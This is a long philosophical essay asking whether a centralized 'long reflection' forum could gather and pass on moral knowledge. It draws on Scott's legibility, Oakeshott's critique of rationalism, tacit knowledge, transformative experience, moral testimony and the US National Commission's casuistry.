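### Would a long reflection meet Scott's conditions for disaster?

Scott thinks the worst schemes combined four conditions: an administrative ordering that made society legible, a "high-modernist" ideology, a state willing and able to coerce people, and a civil society too weak to resist. High modernism is his term for great confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines. He was writing about 20th-century states, but his conditions are a useful check on proposals for a long reflection.

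Any version of centralized moral deliberation that ends in one verdict needs some administrative ordering, because the forum would have to classify what billions of people value before it could compare their views. The version in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* needs the least, since it relies in large part on diverse societies and migration between them.

Scott's description of high modernism could come to fit a long reflection, even though the case for one begins with doubt about present values. The reflection is supposed to reduce that doubt. After 10,000 years of debate among very intelligent people, a forum might be more confident than any planner in history, and it would be advising a civilization about to settle the galaxy. *For A Deep Reflection* comes closest to Scott's description, because it proposes collective planning and relies on advanced AI. *The Precipice* is further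 from it, because Ord asks only for enough confidence to take the next bold step.

The versions differ most over coercion. Ord hopes for a bare minimum of binding rules, whereas *For A Deep Reflection* would bar private actors from transforming the universe on their own initiative, and somebody would have to enforce that ban. Hanson and Stocker argue that making everyone wait would take far more power than proponents admit. If they are right, even a mild proposal could meet this condition.

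The strength of civil society would depend on whether people could refuse or leave. Free migration, which MacAskill favours, would help. Hanson predicts that people would come to see a static world as proper. If he is right, resistance might weaken over the centuries without anyone suppressing it.

*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that Scott should have criticized authoritarianism first, and legibility much less. It compares his list of conditions for the worst state disasters to saying that the worst wildfires need dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist.

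The objection explains the scale of the suffering in Tanzania and the Soviet Union, but it doesn't explain why the foresters misjudged the soil. Coercion also made ignorance worse. While ujamaa was voluntary, most farmers' reluctance was a sign that they saw something wrong with it, and force removed that sign. A forum without power to coerce could still make the same kind of mistake as the foresters, though people would be free to ignore its conclusion.

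### What would make moral life legible?

Scott writes about land, names and cities, so any moral counterpart of legibility is an extrapolation from his work. A forum comparing the ways of life of 10 billion people might turn each one into a set of positions that participants can rank or vote on. In a village where grown children look after their parents, the practice includes knowing how to help a proud father without humiliating him, which brother should pay after a bad harvest, and when a daughter has done enough and may leave. On the forum's list, this becomes "children have a duty to support their parents", with a figure for how strongly the villagers agree. People in a city with generous state pensions might agree just as strongly but mean something quite different by it.

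The list would still be useful, just as Route 77 is. Strangers could learn that they agree, and a daughter who felt trapped could find out that people elsewhere had objected to the same thing.

The greater danger is that people would change to fit the list. France once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, so peasants built with as few as possible, which Scott thinks damaged rural health for more than a century. On Java, Dutch officials gave separate courts, schools and headmen to a loosely connected group they classed as "Chinese", although its members did not describe themselves that way. After about 60 years, people had embraced the category as an identity. A forum that gave each moral tradition its own seats and spokesmen might make the traditions more fixed and separate in the same way. It could later consult them and wrongly conclude that its categories had been accurate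 from the start.

In a letter to the Cato Unbound symposium, the political theorist Jacob Levy says that Scott takes planners more seriously than Hayek does. On Levy's reading, Scott's planners respond to their lack of information by reshaping society until they know most of what they need to administer it, and they often succeed.

A simplified morality could also seem to work at first, as the forests did. People who adopted a short official code would have grown up with older practices and could fill the code's gaps with habits learned from them, but their grandchildren might have only the code. Nobody has observed this happening to a whole civilization, and people might develop new habits as fast as they lost old ones. But if the parallel holds, a few good decades would not prove that the forum had included everything important.

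### Why did Scott disagree with Hayek about markets?

Scott's criticism of planners resembles Hayek's, but he denied that it was a case for unrestrained markets. He thought large-scale capitalism simplified the world as much as the state did, but that capitalists needed the simplification to be profitable.

Reamer traces the disagreement to Hayek's own description of prices. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials, and said that prices pass on only the most essential information. Reamer points out that this is a kind of legibility, and that people can disagree about what is essential. Someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can see how the hens live, while a supermarket shopper sees a price and perhaps a label, and might be appalled to see the farm.

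Reamer also thinks Hayek and Scott had different kinds of knowledge in mind. Hayek's examples are mostly facts, which he wanted people to be able to use, while Scott cared about skills and whether they would survive. A rise in the price of maize might help a farmer decide how much to plant, but competition might replace the farmer's methods with standard ones that look cheaper over five years but ruin the soil over 50. Reamer grants that Hayek comes much closer to Scott when defending inherited moral rules.

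The political scientist Henry Farrell takes the criticism further in a passage that Cato Unbound reprints. He argues that global markets work by sorting goods into standard grades, which destroys the tacit knowledge that Hayek's admirers say markets communicate. Timothy Lee, another participant, replies that everyone who passes on information leaves some of it out. He thinks the important question is how, and how much, to standardize, and that decentralized institutions tend to do this well because rival standards can compete. If shops sell rubbery tomatoes, a rival can set a stricter standard and sell better ones. Levy adds that a farmer tempted to sell land by a high price is in a very different moral situation from one driven off it by an army.

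In his reply, Scott said that institutions should be more like languages and less like markets. A language is highly standardized, yet nobody controls it, and any speaker can introduce a word that others may pick up. He accepted that competition among small producers is fairly similar to this, but thought big firms use their wealth to rig the rules.

MacAskill's idea of dividing the universe into shares and letting people trade them avoids a central verdict, but Scott's argument suggests that trade could still wipe out ways of life whose value is hard to price. If morality changed the way language does, it would avoid both problems. However, this would not give civilization a conclusion to act on, and a moral view, like a word, could spread widely without being accurate.

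### Was city life more like a forest or a moral question?

The writer Jane Jacobs made a similar case about cities in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), and Scott relies on her heavily. Planners of the time liked to separate homes from shops and workplaces and to replace crowded old districts with towers and lawns. Jacobs argued that crowded streets with mixed uses were often safer, because shopkeepers, residents and passers-by watched them throughout the day.

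Her best example is Boston's North End, which planners classed as a slum because it was old and densely built. A planner she telephoned told her it ought to be cleared. He then looked up the figures and found that its death rate was 8.8 per thousand, against 11.2 for the city, and that it had little delinquency. He admitted that he enjoyed walking there, but because of his training, he still considered the district a slum.

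Jacobs's subject is closer to morality than forestry is. A safe street depends on buildings and opening hours, but also on unwritten standards of behaviour among strangers, such as when to step in and when to mind one's own business. A shopkeeper who holds a neighbour's spare keys without asking about her visitors is tactful as well as useful. In a 2014 issue of the journal *COSMOS + TAXIS* devoted to Michael Oakeshott, Gene Callahan and Sanford Ikeda discuss Jacobs's work as a critique of rationalism, the attitude that Oakeshott attacked in politics.

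However, Jacobs put much of what she saw into a book. Planners read it, and many now recommend short blocks and mixed uses. A forum could learn from observers like her, even if it could never run a particular street as well as the people who live there. Her success counts against premise 3 of the knowledge objection, which says that people cannot convey most of the relevant knowledge to a forum.

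### How far can failed schemes support the objection?

Scott's cases show how ignorance at the centre can cause a disaster, but not how often large central schemes fail, because he chose cases that had failed. If nine out of ten such schemes had gone well, he could still have written the same book about the tenth.

The eradication of smallpox is an obvious example of a centralized scheme that succeeded. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The disease was much the same everywhere, one vaccine worked against it, and anyone could see whether it was still spreading. Even with a goal and a vaccine supplied by the centre, the campaign needed local knowledge. In many places, health workers stopped trying to vaccinate everybody and instead asked local people where the sick were, then vaccinated those around them.

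Some moral questions may resemble smallpox in that a central authority can act on them without detailed local knowledge. Slavery is wrong regardless of local conditions, and an authority can ban it everywhere without understanding every plantation. The economist Brad DeLong makes a related point about power in the symposium. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian could not see what went on in the Egyptian countryside, and a landlord's hired soldiers could beat up tenants there. DeLong therefore answers "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the claim that local arrangements protect people. Scott agreed, replying that local practices often include oppression and that legibility is morally neutral because its worth depends on what people use it for.

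A more basic difficulty is that the forestry and village cases seem to be about means. The foresters wanted timber and Nyerere wanted his people to be better off, but both chose bad methods. The purpose of a long reflection would be to find out what is worth wanting. Someone could accept everything Scott says about forestry and still think that a forum could work out the right ends, if it left the methods to local people.

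The distinction between mistakes about means and mistakes about ends is less clear in the cases themselves. The foresters' tables left out the fodder, medicine and kindling that other people wanted from the forest, so the foresters misjudged what the forest was for as well as how to grow it. Ujamaa also contained a view of how people ought to live. *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard* (Askew, 2008) begins with the anthropologist James Ferguson's remark that the economic arguments of African socialism "were always moral arguments". A farmer who did not move may have been rejecting communal life as well as bad land.

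But these omitted purposes were not tacit, since villagers could have told the foresters that they needed the leaves for fodder. A forum whose members were willing to listen could collect many such facts. Scott's evidence is strongest for skills, such as farming a particular hillside, and he doesn't show that knowing what is worth pursuing is a skill of the same sort.

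## Why did Oakeshott think reflection can damage moral life?

Michael Oakeshott, an English philosopher who became a professor at the London School of Economics in 1951, argued that knowing how to live well is largely a skill, like farming a hillside. He thought people could damage this skill by reflecting on morality in the wrong way. If he was right, a long reflection might fail to collect some moral knowledge and also destroy it.

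### What can someone learn from a cookery book?

In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), Oakeshott distinguishes technical from practical knowledge. People can put technical knowledge into rules and learn it from a book, but practical knowledge exists only in use, and people acquire it by spending time with someone who has it. Falck's *Romanticism in Politics* repeats some of Oakeshott's examples. The Highway Code contains part of the technique of driving and a cookery book contains the technique of cooking, but without practical knowledge such rules are "dead and meaningless". A cook following the instruction to simmer a sauce until it thickens still has to see when it is thick enough and notice when it is about to burn.

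Oakeshott returned to the cookery book in "Political Education" (1951). Someone who had never seen anyone cook could not start from a recipe, because its author assumes readers already know roughly what to expect. People cooked long before they wrote recipes, and a recipe abridges what cooks do.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a contemporary of Oakeshott's, argued on logical grounds that rules cannot be enough. *The Critique of Scientism*, by McIntyre, explains his argument as a regress. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, then choosing the right rule, which also takes intelligence, would require another rule, and choosing that one would require a third. Nobody could ever begin, so at some point people must know how to do things without consulting a rule.

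Oakeshott's Rationalist refuses to count practical knowledge as knowledge. In a passage reprinted in The New Atlantis, he tries to live each day as if it were his first and believes "that to form a habit is to fail". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016), the Rationalist mistakenly treats rules as a substitute for experience, when people drew those rules from experience and need more experience to use them.

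### Where would a forum's principles come from?

Oakeshott thought that political ideologies are abridgements too. His best example is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, which he thought summarized how the English already managed their affairs. Eighteenth-century readers in America and France instead took it for a set of first principles to put into practice. Oakeshott also traced the French Declaration of the Rights of Man to the common-law rights of Englishmen.

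In "Rational Conduct" (1950), Oakeshott makes a similar point about the Victorians who designed bloomers for women cyclists. They believed they had considered only the mechanics of bodies and bicycles, but without noticing, they had also asked what an Englishwoman could decently wear in 1880. Otherwise, they might have designed shorts. According to Contemporary Thinkers, the essay's lesson is that even the most ardent reformers rely on a tradition.

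If this is right, a forum's principles would be abridgements of the ways of life its members knew, however abstract the wording. Suppose that after arguing over thousands of cases, the members agreed that everyone should respect the considered wishes of every conscious being. They would know fairly well what they meant by "considered", but settlers in another star system a few centuries later might have only the sentence, without the cases that had made its meaning clear.

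The forum could send the cases along with the principle, as legal systems publish judgments as well as statutes, and it could send people trained to use them. It would also have 10,000 years of changing manners in which to notice its own assumptions, far longer than the Victorians had. And a principle can be true far from where people first thought of it. Surveyors needed geometry to measure fields, but its theorems also hold for people without fields. Oakeshott's account of where principles come from therefore gives a reason to expect that people elsewhere will have trouble applying them, but it doesn't show that the principles are false there.

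### What are the two forms of moral life?

Oakeshott's essay "The Tower of Babel" (1948) most directly addresses a civilization that stops to reflect. He uses the biblical story as an image of people trying to reach perfection by the shortest route. *The Religious Sensibility of Michael Oakeshott* (2012) quotes his description of this as seeking "virtue as the crow flies". Oakeshott later used the title "The Tower of Babel" for a different essay, about a people consumed by greed, published in *On History* (1983).

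The 1948 essay contrasts a morality of habit with a morality of ideals. In a morality of habit, people handle ordinary situations as they have learned to, without applying a rule or thinking of an ideal. A woman who finds a wallet returns it without thinking that she is being honest. She learned to behave this way as she learned her native language, by living among people who did. She may be unable to explain her conduct. The habits change slowly, as a language does.

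In a morality of ideals, people decide what to do by consulting ideals they have put into words. They first have to define the ideals, then defend them against critics, then work out what they require in each situation, so everyone needs to be something of a philosopher. A man who finds the wallet asks what honesty requires, and perhaps whether justice would allow him to give the money to someone poorer than its owner.

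Oakeshott says that neither a morality of habit nor a morality of ideals exists alone. People with only habits could not criticize or explain what they did, and their customs could decay into superstition. *オークショット「バベルの塔」(5)【最終】西洋道徳の苦境* (2022), a Japanese commentary on the essay, quotes his statement in English that a morality consisting only of ideals is "not, by itself, a possible form of morality at all". People know how to be kind mainly because they have seen kind people act. In "Rationalism in Politics", Oakeshott compares moral ideals to a sediment suspended in the liquid of a social or religious tradition, and says that rationalists have poured away the liquid and left everyone to choke on the grit.

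Every actual morality is therefore a mixture of habit and reflection on ideals, and Oakeshott was concerned with which part dominates. If habit dominates, people can act with confidence and still use reflection to criticize and reform what they do. He thought that ideals dominate in the modern West, and that this made moral life unstable.

### Why would a morality of ideals be unstable?

One reason is that the habit of reflection makes people hesitate when they need to act, since even people who are sure of their ideals may be unsure how to apply them. Oakeshott warns that "moral reflection may come to inhibit moral sensibility", in a passage that Chor-Yung Cheung quotes in the Cosmos + Taxis issue on Oakeshott. A nurse who keeps asking whether sitting with a dying patient is the best use of the next hour may become more consistent and less attentive to the patient.

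Pursuing one ideal also tends to make people neglect others. *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the paradoxes* (Laursen, 2013) quotes Oakeshott's remark that "every moral ideal is potentially an obsession". Each ideal has an equally admirable opposite, as liberty has order and justice has charity. Someone who pursues justice above everything can become merciless, whereas people with good habits often balance justice and charity without naming either.

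Finally, he thought a system of ideals is rigid. Habits can change a little at a time, but people who turn their ideals into a system defend the whole of it, so it resists change until it collapses. His main example is Christianity. Early Christians shared a way of behaving, he says, but by the middle of the third century their morality had become the pursuit of stated ideals, just as faith in a person had become belief in a creed. Critics could then attack the ideals, and defenders exaggerated and hardened them in reply.

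Christian morality is a strange example of instability, since by this account it has lasted in its idealized form for some 1,700 years. Oakeshott could answer that good habits survived underneath. He points out that people are still disturbed by a man who preaches social justice but lacks ordinary decency, and takes this as evidence that ideals have not taken over completely. But if he credits habit whenever a morality lasts and blames ideals whenever it is in trouble, it is hard to see what historical evidence could count against him. His claim about hesitation is easier to believe, because most people have known someone who thinks too much about how to be a good friend, but it is much less certain that a whole society can suffer from this.

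Oakeshott was willing to let individuals pursue perfection. He compared life to a gamble in which each person may bet on the favourite or an outsider, but "society should always back the field". A reformer or a saint can take the risk because the surrounding society hasn't taken it too, so other people can carry on as before if the experiment fails.

A defender of the long reflection might say that it keeps options open better than anything else could, since MacAskill wants people to lock in as little as possible until they know more. That is a good answer while the reflection lasts. But if it ended in a single verdict that guided the whole of civilization, everyone would be committed to the same view, with no surrounding society to carry on if that view failed.

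The damage that Oakeshott feared could begin well before the deliberation reached a verdict. People's habits might not survive the worldwide debate that MacAskill pictured in 2018 if it shaped how they brought up children and treated neighbours, but they would be fairly safe if most people lived much as before and joined in only occasionally. The proposal in *For A Deep Reflection* would put these habits at the least risk during the deliberation itself, because AI would do most of the thinking and might finish in a few years.

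### Would a long reflection make humanity an enterprise?

In *On Human Conduct* (1975), Oakeshott contrasts two kinds of association. Members of an enterprise association share a goal, as employees of a firm do, and managers can assign them parts in achieving it. Members of a civil association share laws but no goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the role of those laws with Thomas Hobbes's comparison of laws to hedges, which keep travellers on the road without determining where they go.

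Oakeshott had no objection to enterprises that people are free to leave. People usually can't leave a state so freely, so a state run as an enterprise makes them serve purposes that others have chosen. He accepted that every actual state is partly an enterprise.

Ord's proposal has elements of both. He imagines humanity as a single coherent agent, and so treats it as having something to achieve. But he also wants few binding rules, and a ban on engineering plagues would leave people free to live as they liked. A ban on settling other star systems is harder to classify. It is an ordinary rule for living together if it is meant to stop settlers from endangering others or seizing what belongs to everyone. But if everyone must wait until humanity has found out what it should do with the galaxy, the ban serves an enterprise. People who disliked that enterprise could hardly leave it, because the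 ban would forbid the obvious way to leave, which is to settle another star system.

*Viatopia* comes closer to civil association because it would protect a process without choosing its outcome. But MacAskill hopes it will lead to a near-best future, whereas Oakeshott says in "Political Education" that people engaged in politics sail a sea with "neither starting-place nor appointed destination".

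This is mainly an argument about freedom, since people whom a government had conscripted into a search for moral truth might still find it. But it also bears on knowledge. Oakeshott writes that an enterprise state has less room for activities that are "eccentric or indifferent to its purpose", and people who pursue such activities may learn things that the members of a forum hadn't thought to ask about.

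### Does a conversation need a conclusion?

Oakeshott also distinguished conversation from argument. An argument succeeds if it settles a question. In a conversation, people can change the subject, and they lose nothing if they part without agreeing. In "The Voice of Poetry in the Conversation of Mankind" (1959), he uses this distinction to describe how science, history, poetry and practical life are related. Each has its own standards, so a poem cannot refute a theory in physics, but people can still gain from moving between them.

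*Conserving Politics* (2014), an essay on Oakeshott and political theory, complains that philosophers such as John Rawls and Robert Nozick join the conversation in order to end it. The same complaint applies to hopes that the long reflection will produce a lasting consensus. MacAskill would take lasting disagreement as a reason to doubt that there was a fact to find, but for Oakeshott it could mean that the conversation was going well.

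A conversation can preserve knowledge that an argument would lose. A monk who has learned something from 40 years of silence may be a poor debater, and a forum that kept only the views people could defend would soon drop his. But a conversation has no way to drop views that should be dropped, and civilization will sometimes have to make a decision, such as whether to launch a ship. Oakeshott knew that politics requires decisions. He thought that political arguments could make one choice more convincing than another but could never prove it correct, so a forum could still give advice, though with less finality than Ord hopes for.

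Letwin (2022) argues that politicians are abandoning reasoned argument and verified claims, and that this unreason now threatens liberal democracy by destroying the conversation it depends on. If so, conversation needs some of the discipline of argument, and the more rigorous debate Ord wants would help to protect it.

### Was Oakeshott against reason?

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, read "Rationalism in Politics" and in 1948 sent Oakeshott his own paper "Utopia and Violence". Oakeshott replied that he opposed rationalism, not reason. He thought reason should criticize habits and keep them from turning into superstition, without trying to replace them. He gives reason and habit the same roles in "The Tower of Babel", where he complains that modern people ask self-conscious thought to create their morality and leave habit to criticize it.

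Oakeshott's view leaves considerable room for the long reflection. A forum that examined existing practices for faults would be using reason as he thought it should be used. His objection would apply to a forum that tried to write its own morality, and the proposals allow either kind. But he gives no way to measure how much criticism habits can withstand over 10,000 years.

Some readers thought Oakeshott distrusted thinking more than his letter to Popper suggests. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Right Stuff*, the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb objected in 1975 that he tended to "equate ideology with ideas" and to distrust both. She also thought that a conservative disposition would be no match for radical creeds. A society that relied on good habits might therefore need people who could argue for them.

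Oakeshott faces a similar difficulty with his best-known remark about Hayek, that Hayek's "plan to resist all planning" might be better than its opposite but belonged to "the same style of politics". Cheung defends the remark by arguing that Hayek turned a liberal tradition into a doctrine because he wanted to restate its principles as practical guides. But Oakeshott's preference for habit is also a general view about how people should live, so people who read his essays and resolved to trust their society's habits would be pursuing an ideal.

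Oakeshott had a partial defence, because he held that philosophy explains conduct and doesn't prescribe it. As he put it, a theory of jokes is not itself a joke. In "The Tower of Babel" he claims only to expose a self-deception, and he offers no cure. Yet he also calls the rule of ideals a "misrule", which suggests he is judging it as well as explaining it.

Oakeshott's diagnosis can still be true despite this difficulty, since a general claim about the limits of general claims can be true, but the difficulty makes the diagnosis awkward to turn into policy. If humanity debated the matter and then forbade any forum from ever guiding civilization, one debate would have settled the question for everyone.

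### Can habit settle questions that nobody has faced?

A morality of habit seems to give no guidance where nobody has had a chance to form habits. Suppose a conscious AI system can make a million copies of itself. Should it get a million votes? The custom of one person, one vote developed among people who could not copy themselves.

Oakeshott thought people should answer new questions by looking for what their existing practices already suggest, which he called pursuing "intimations". In "Political Education", for example, he says the only good argument for giving women the vote was that they already had most of the other rights of citizens, so refusing them the vote had become incoherent. People could see this without a theory of natural rights.

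That method works best when existing practices agree, and for the copied AI system they don't. Shareholders may cast many votes, citizens only one, and animals none. Somebody has to decide which comparison is best, and that takes the explicit reasoning that Oakeshott wanted to keep subordinate.

Oakeshott's account of women's suffrage also benefits from hindsight. *Conservatism in Britain*, a 1957 essay, objects that he counts any successful revolt against tradition as part of the tradition, so no revolt can be evidence against him. Before women won the vote, opponents of suffrage could also claim to be following their country's practices, and a record of those practices was not enough to show which side was right.

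A forum would have some of the same trouble with the copied AI system. If Oakeshott is right that principles abridge experience, the forum's members could only extend principles drawn from lives in which nobody could be copied. They could reason about the case far more carefully than habit alone would allow, but they would have no practical knowledge of how to treat such systems until people had lived alongside them.

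## What moral knowledge cannot be handed to a forum?

No forum can collect knowledge that nobody has yet, but Hayek, Scott and Oakeshott wrote mostly about knowledge that people already have and find hard to pass on. In morality, this might include skill in judging particular cases, knowing from experience what a certain life is like, and tacit knowledge. A hospice nurse who can't write down what she knows may still be able to bring it to the forum by joining or by training some of its members. The forum also has to pass knowledge back to other people, and those who take its conclusion on trust may not understand it.

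### Can rules capture what a kind person sees?

Aristotle used the word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to judge well what to do in particular circumstances. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that young people can be excellent at geometry but don't seem to have practical wisdom, because it takes experience. If he is right, ethics is much less like mathematics than MacAskill's 2018 view implies.

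In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) builds on Aristotle. A kind person can tell when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell regards this sensitivity as knowledge. This knowledge has to cover more than other people's feelings. Suppose a teacher knows that Adam will be upset if Beth gets a prize she has earned. A kind teacher will recognize that Beth's claim to the prize is what matters here, so a teacher can't be fully kind without also being fair. McDowell extends this reasoning to all the virtues and concludes that they are aspects of a single ability to see what a situation requires.

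If someone could write down, as rules, everything that a person with this ability knows, others could work out what to do by applying the rules to the facts of each case. McDowell thinks no reasonably adult moral outlook can be written down this way. However subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. She need not have changed her mind, because no formula had ever captured what she thought.

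Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, describes a television report about a disabled woman whose benefits did not cover her rent and food. She started a telephone answering service from her bed, so the local office cut her benefits and told her to repay some of the money. She later killed herself. The reporter said there should be a rule to prevent such things. Toulmin noticed that he asked for another rule rather than for officials with discretion to bend the existing ones. Legislators could write the rule, but if McDowell is right, it too would give the wrong result in some later case.

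People who resist this conclusion often assume that a judgement is arbitrary unless it follows from a rule. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and believes he is doing the same as before. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out, and he could misunderstand any further instruction. Even in arithmetic, people rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, so a moral judgement isn't irrational just because it relies on such a sense.

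A forum could respond by publishing considerations instead of verdicts. It might say that a promise always counts for something, and leave people to decide how much it counts in each case. This would not satisfy McDowell, because he doesn't think virtuous people weigh considerations against each other. In his view, the danger a courageous rescuer faces while saving a life gives her no reason at all to leave, so she has nothing to weigh against saving it. But this is a very demanding picture of virtue, and someone who rejects it can agree that rules never settle every case and still find a list of considerations useful.

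McDowell's account of moral teaching is more helpful to a defender of the forum. A teacher discusses why the actions in a few examples were right, and the pupil learns to handle new cases. When two adults disagree, one can sometimes describe the case in a way that brings the other to see it differently. People can therefore convey this knowledge even though they can't codify it. A forum could also follow Aristotle's advice to heed experienced people even when they can't prove what they say. But it could not turn what it learned into a code that people elsewhere could apply without using their own judgement.

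McDowell says this kind of teaching depends on a common human nature and shared ways of life. The same examples might not teach the same things to the far more intelligent participants MacAskill imagines. A forum would also have to decide whose judgement to trust. Many slave owners presumably thought they saw clearly what a situation required. McDowell admits that selfish fantasy distorts what people see, and he denies that anyone can demonstrate the rationality of virtue from the outside.

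### Who knows where the shoe pinches?

The American philosopher John Dewey remarked in 1927 that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He was arguing against government by experts, who he thought would lose touch with people's needs as they became a separate class. But the wearer can tell the shoemaker where it hurts, and Dewey valued voting largely because it forces people to discuss and consult beforehand, which brings their troubles to light. His remark is therefore a reason for a forum to consult widely, and only a weak reason to think it must fail.

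The philosopher L. A. Paul describes knowledge that is harder to report. In her terms, an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it. She argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. They can't know what it would be like, so they can't judge how good it would be.

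A forum comparing ways of life could ask people who had tried two of them, as John Stuart Mill suggested for comparing pleasures, but some experiences change what people want. A mother who says parenthood was better than her old life may be judging by preferences that parenthood gave her. A monk who left his family might say monastic life was better for a similar reason. More witnesses would not show the forum which preferences to use.

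In *Mother Knows Best*, Woollard applies Paul's idea to the abortion debate. After being pregnant, she found that much of the philosophical literature made pregnancy sound like lying in a clean bed for nine months, attached to someone by a small tube. She distinguishes having information from grasping what it means. Someone can know that pregnancy often causes sickness without grasping what it is like to vomit every 20 minutes while their body changes in many other ways. Woollard argues that anyone who wants to show that abortion is wrong must either defend extremely controversial premises or engage with what pregnancy is like.

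She thinks memoirs and other narratives can give people who have never been pregnant a partial grasp of it, though never a full one. She doesn't conclude that they should stay out of the debate. She leaves open how people should reason together when some can't fully grasp the relevant facts, a question a forum would need to answer.

*Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath 2018) is more optimistic about how much people can share. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans, and it would be strange to insist that she has learned nothing about what war is like. On Cath's account, people can learn facts about how an experience feels from stories and testimony, but can know those facts first-hand only by having the experience. Cath adds in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that this knowledge comes in degrees. Paul's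 argument may therefore move from the true claim that outsiders lack full knowledge to the doubtful claim that they know too little to judge.

How much first-hand knowledge a forum needs depends on the question. A jury can convict a torturer even if none of its members has been tortured, but deciding whether a life of raising children is better than a life of solitary prayer requires a much finer comparison. The long reflection is supposed to identify terrible lives and also rank good ones. A forum could probably do the first from testimony, but would have more trouble with the second.

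### What do people know but cannot tell?

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the words "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize one face among thousands but usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi argued that they rely on the features while attending to the face as a whole. A pianist likewise relies on her fingers while attending to the music, and may stumble if she starts to think about her fingers. Such knowledge is hard to describe partly because people must attend to what they normally rely on without noticing.

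Many moral judgements are like this. Someone may hear that an apology is insincere without knowing whether the words, the pause or the tone gave it away. Polanyi can allow that this person may be following a rule they can't state, whereas McDowell needs the stronger claim that no rule could capture what they pick up.

Polanyi also described a way around the difficulty. Police would show a witness a large collection of noses, mouths and other features, from which she would assemble the face she remembered. She could then communicate a face she could not have described, although Polanyi pointed out that she still couldn't say how she matched the pictures to her memory. A forum could similarly play people recorded apologies and ask which ones seemed sincere. Machines might find the pattern in their answers.

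A forum that had people's verdicts without their grounds would struggle to tell tacit knowledge from tacit prejudice. If most listeners distrusted a speaker's apology, they might have noticed a telling pause or disliked his accent. They might not know which, so asking them would not settle it. The forum would have to test their judgements in other ways, for instance by having actors read the same apology in different accents.

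Polanyi thought apprentices could pick up skills that their masters couldn't explain. A 1974 study by the sociologist Harry Collins supports him. Collins examined laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser and found that no team succeeded using written instructions alone. The teams that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Tacit knowledge can therefore reach a forum if the right people spend enough time with its members. But apprenticeships are slow, so a forum could arrange only a limited number, and it would have to choose whom to learn from before it knew what they had to teach.

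### Can people accept a moral conclusion on trust?

People who couldn't follow a forum's whole argument would have to rely on moral testimony, which means taking someone's word on a moral question. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat, asks a friend, and simply believes the answer. Many philosophers think this is odd in a way that taking the friend's word on whether animals feel pain is not.

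Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but thinks they usually can't gain moral understanding that way. She explains understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about another, similar case. Developing these abilities takes practice, as learning to swim does. Hills also thinks that an action is morally worthy only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for those reasons.

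The best reply is that people take moral advice all the time, and often should. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, describes a couple wondering whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. Because they stand to gain, they sensibly ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Sliwa also thinks that some people are better at certain judgements because they have had more practice. Learning to recognize unfairness may be like learning to read X-rays, where a doctor must see many images before she can tell disease from harmless blotches. A beginner who defers to an experienced colleague gets the right answer and gradually learns to find it herself.

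Sliwa's argument favors a forum that collects knowledge, because if judging cases is a skill that comes with experience, the forum can use an experienced nurse's verdict even if she can't explain it. However, moral judgements seldom get as clear a test as a doctor's reading of an X-ray, which is often shown to be right or wrong later, when a surgeon operates or the patient gets worse. Hills notes that nobody accredits moral experts and that people disagree a great deal about ethics, though she adds that one needs only someone who is right about the question at hand.

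Trusting the forum is less satisfactory once it has finished. Hills allows that someone with poor judgement may do better to follow advice than to work things out for themselves. If the forum's conclusion were a simple prohibition, such as a ban on creating beings who can only suffer, people could obey it without understanding why. But settlers with only a general account of the good life would have to apply it to new cases, and testimony usually doesn't give people that ability.

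### How did the National Commission reach agreement?

The strongest evidence that a forum can use practical judgement comes from American research ethics. In 1974, after several scandals over experiments on people, Congress established the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Five of its 11 members were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. They had to say, among other things, when researchers could experiment on prisoners and young children. The ethicist Albert Jonsen was a commissioner, and Toulmin worked with the commission for several years.

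Toulmin says the members almost always came close to agreeing, even on quite detailed recommendations, though many observers had expected endless disagreement. He recalls one joking that a vote of six to five would now decide matters of eternal principle. The members could agree this closely, he says, as long as they took one difficult type of case at a time and compared it with easier ones. For example, such a group might start with a harmless test that could help a sick child, then ask what changes if the test is painful, or if it could help only other children.

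The members gave different reasons for accepting the recommendations, with Catholics citing Catholic principles and humanists citing humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their shared judgements than of the principles supposedly behind them. He and Jonsen later defended this way of reasoning from case to case, known as casuistry, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

If their account is right, premise 3 of the knowledge objection is too strong. The commissioners brought their judgement with them and applied it together, without first having to convert it into rules. A forum that worked from cases, and gave seats to nurses, parents and former prisoners as well as philosophers, might use much knowledge that none of its members could write down.

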